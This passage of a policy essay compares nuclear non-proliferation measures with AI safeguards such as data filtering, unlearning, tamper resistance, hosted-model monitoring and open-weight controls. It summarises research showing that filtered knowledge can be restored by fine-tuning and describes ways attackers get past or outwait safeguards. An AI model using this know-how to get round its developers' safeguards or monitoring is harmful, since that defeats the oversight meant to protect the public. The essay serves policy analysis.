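| Nuclear measure | AI measure | Where the likeness lies |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Data filtering | Mostly in the name: dilution leaves the dangerous material in the mixture, while filtering keeps the knowledge out |
| Spiking | Tamper resistance | In the mechanism: both leave the danger in place and make it harder to work with |
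| Active-use denial | Weights that fail when altered | In the name only: the holder can start again with another copy |

Unlearning is a closer match for dilution, because the knowledge stays in the weights and is only harder to reach. Filtering is more like converting a research reactor. The reactor's owner no longer has weapons-usable fuel and would need an enrichment plant to make it, just as the holder of a filtered model would need specialised text and rented chips to restore the missing knowledge. The nuclear barrier is much higher, because few countries have an enrichment plant, while almost anyone can rent chips.

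O'Brien and colleagues also tried to spoil the knowledge, much as some people had hoped to spoil plutonium by adding plutonium-238. They had an AI model rewrite biology papers so that they were wrong, and mixed these into the training data. They expected adding false facts to protect a model better than only removing true ones, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the trained model's score on the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model still learned enough about the subject from them to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

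Spiking and tamper resistance are both meant to make processing slower and more expensive, but radiation is a more dependable obstacle while it lasts, because it injures people however they handle the material. A failed attempt at fine-tuning wastes only computing time, and some tamper-resistance methods failed once other researchers tried different attacks. Radiation would also have interfered with inspectors' measurements, and weights that resist fine-tuning could similarly hinder researchers who alter a model to find out how dangerous it could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

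Active-use denial was meant to disable a plant long enough for help to arrive. Model weights that stop working when altered could not provide that delay, because the holder can keep an untouched copy and nobody outside receives an alarm.

A better counterpart is the developer's control over a hosted model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, it cut off every user at once, and none could access the servers to restore service. The nuclear version was weaker because the plant's operators knew the equipment and could repair it.

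### Copies, counting and falling costs

Copying lowers the cost per user of getting past a barrier. Every government that wants to extract plutonium from its own spent fuel has to pay for a plant, but only one person or group has to pay to restore a model's missing knowledge, because others can copy the result. If the restoration costs $50,000 and 1,000 people download the model, the average cost is $50 per user, all of it paid by whoever did the restoration.

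The developer cannot take back the original weights or the altered ones. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) contrasts this with nuclear assistance, where other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders.

Copying a set of weights also defeats material accounting, the basic method of nuclear inspection, because the original stays in place and nothing is missing.

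Chips are the closest thing AI has to a material that inspectors could count. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think chips are a poor substitute for uranium or plutonium. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have taken advanced chips to China in large numbers, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed.

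Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful, because both technologies need finite physical inputs and few countries can make the best chips. Hatz describes a similar argument by Baker (2023), who thought countries could verify an AI treaty if they focused on hardware. Both arguments are more convincing for training a leading model than for running one. Counting chips would not show who has a copy of the finished weights. Hatz notes that other researchers who favour controls on computing concede this, because releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

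Falling costs limit how long any safeguard stays useful. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If breaking a hosted model's safeguards would take six months, an attacker might do better to wait for an equally capable open-weight model.

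The next model may also have no safeguards to remove. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicts that developers' choices about safeguards will vary more as more developers build models, and that some countries will remain permissive even if others require safeguards. It cites Mistral, a French company that released some weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own.

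Nuclear technology also became easier to get, as Khan's network showed. But that took years, and a buyer still had to build and run the centrifuges.

### When the holder is one person

The nuclear verdict assumed that whoever controls the material also has money, scientists and time. That is usually true of a government but often not of someone who has downloaded a model. An amateur with open weights has the same access as an owner but may have fewer resources than an organised group of thieves.

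Safeguards may therefore help more against some holders than the nuclear argument predicts. Someone who can follow fine-tuning instructions may still be unable to collect good text on a specialised subject or tell whether the altered model's answers are right. The closest nuclear case is a small country with a converted research reactor and no enrichment plant.

This protection lasts only until someone more skilled publishes a restored model. Filtering is most useful when the people who can restore the knowledge have little reason to share it.

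Individuals as a group are also harder to deter than governments. A government considering a bomb has to think about inspectors, sanctions and military attack, and other governments can negotiate with it. Police can prosecute someone who misuses a model, but nobody can monitor or bargain with everyone who has a copy. Protection against individuals therefore depends more on controlling what they still need after the model has answered, such as synthetic DNA.

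### Where AI has the advantage

The developer of a hosted model can watch and correct misuse more closely than anyone in the nuclear system can. It can block requests as they arrive and review what a customer has already done. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that an account may contain hundreds of requests, which together reveal more than any one of them. Investigators can also use an attack that has already happened as evidence of intent. Narayanan and Kapoor added that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well this monitoring worked. Unlike the IAEA, a developer also earns money from those it monitors.

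Leaving knowledge out of a model is the other possible advantage, because restoring it can take more work than disabling the model's refusals. Later results make this advantage look less dependable.

Rathi and Radford found the 13-fold advantage of filtering over unlearning only when they removed individual tokens. When they removed whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, restoring the medical ability took only 1.5 times as much text as after unlearning. But the advantage grew with model size, so it might be larger in a leading model.

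Some small models that learn from protein sequences needed very little computation to recover an ability that had been filtered out of their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that models with 8 million and 35 million weights had recovered it by the first check, using less than 40 quadrillion calculations. One H100 chip running at full speed could do that many in under a minute. A recovered model with 3 billion weights performed almost exactly like an unfiltered one after further training. These figures show that restoring filtered knowledge doesn't always take much computation, but they don't predict how much it would take in language models, which are different and usually much larger.

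*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds a theoretical objection. It proves that complete filtering keeps information from the removed documents out of the weights, but that it does not determine how easily the model can learn the subject later. The paper tests this on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights in an equivalent form left its answers unchanged but made it relearn the subject more slowly than the filtered model did, so slow relearning does not prove that knowledge is missing. The result applies to particular attacks with a limited budget, but it means that developers have to test a filtered model's resistance rather than infer it from the training data.

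### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument in 2024 was that a model usually lacks the information needed to detect misuse. A phishing email, which tricks someone into giving up a password, may look like any other message asking the reader to click a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which is never part of the model's input. The only sure way to prevent phishing would be for the model to refuse to write emails.

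They saw the same difficulty in other subjects. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary biology. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of the news and add misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than the nuclear verdict. A government has to remove or avoid co-processing before it can use the plutonium, but they describe misuse that leaves the safeguard untouched. Acton's example of the heavy-water reactor, whose owner breaks no rule, is closer to this kind of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to hosted models, where the nuclear reasoning implies that safeguards should work best.

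They concluded that the main defences should be where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and, for biology, controls on materials. They wanted outsiders to test models, mainly for early warning of what attackers could soon do. A developer has a reason not to look for dangers, because if it found one it couldn't fix, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

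Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did not dismiss model-level safeguards entirely. They made an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. Their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, also accepts that training a model to refuse can hinder casual attackers.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, so a general rule against either is unhelpful. The disagreement is fairly small, because Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions.

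*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving answers that could be used for good or harm only to verified users. Verification would supply some of the context a hosted model lacks, but it would do nothing about open-weight models.

Research on data filtering suggests a limit to the argument about context. Harmful and harmless emails can be identical, so removing a model's ability to write one also removes its ability to write the other. But some technical knowledge is much more specialised, and few honest users need it. O'Brien and colleagues describe filtering this knowledge out of training data as one useful layer of protection. They also see a use for filtering in hosted models. If researchers have tried hard to restore an ability and failed, a jailbreak is less likely to reveal it.

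Narayanan and Kapoor also relied on the claim that AI adds little because information about making pathogens is already on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's evidence on laboratory plans now suggests otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that carrying out a plan is harder than getting one still holds.

### Keeping weights from spreading

Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, so some people want to control who gets them. Hatz describes a strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) that would protect weights and track chips to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. "Chips for Peace", a proposal by O'Keefe, would have member countries regulate their leading developers, share AI's benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that don't join.

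The case for restraint resembles Van Doren's case for storing spent fuel. A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, whereas publication is irreversible. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

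People who worry about dangerous models do not always support a ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, published in July, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. American officials were reportedly considering banning U.S. companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei replied that this would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could do this without publishing its weights.

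Narayanan and Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a general strategy for AI. They count unlearning and limits on fine-tuning as non-proliferation measures, along with licences and export controls. They argue that if society relies on a few guarded models, one leak or a cheaper way to train models could defeat the whole defence. Fewer outside researchers would also have the access they need to study the models' safety.

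The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. It sees no equivalent for AI, and argues that restrictions could delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most. A longer delay would require governments to control open-weight releases and even access to hosted models. The paper favors investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them, for example by using AI to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do.

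A few months can matter if somebody uses them, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026.

Resilience is politically difficult because it needs money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government has done little to provide either. Similarly, the 66 countries in the nuclear evaluation gave top priority to a set of measures that governments then barely tried.

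### Objections to nuclear comparisons

Horowitz and Kahn have two further objections to treating AI like nuclear technology. The first is that AI has far more uses, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. The second is that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, while the value of nuclear weapons is all-or-nothing, because even an old and simple one changes a country's position. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a sharp line between peaceful and military use, and they describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose.

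Hatz defends such comparisons even when the technologies differ. They can supply useful concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and help people avoid repeating failures. Learning that a nuclear measure would not work for AI is also useful. Hatz also reports researchers' warnings that nuclear history is a single case that nobody can rerun to see what caused what.

The objections about sharp lines are weaker against comparisons with the evaluation than against comparisons with the bomb. The evaluation's participants argued for more than two years partly because reprocessing had civilian uses, and France and Japan would not have accepted that it had none. A country could also drift gradually towards a weapons capability through ordinary commercial choices.

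The objection about AI's many uses is harder to answer. A country could give up reprocessing, the most worrying step, and still run its reactors on the once-through cycle at little or no extra cost. Developers may similarly be able to leave a narrow area of biology out of a model. They have no obvious way to do this with hacking, because a model that is good at finding and repairing software flaws can also supply much of what an attacker needs.
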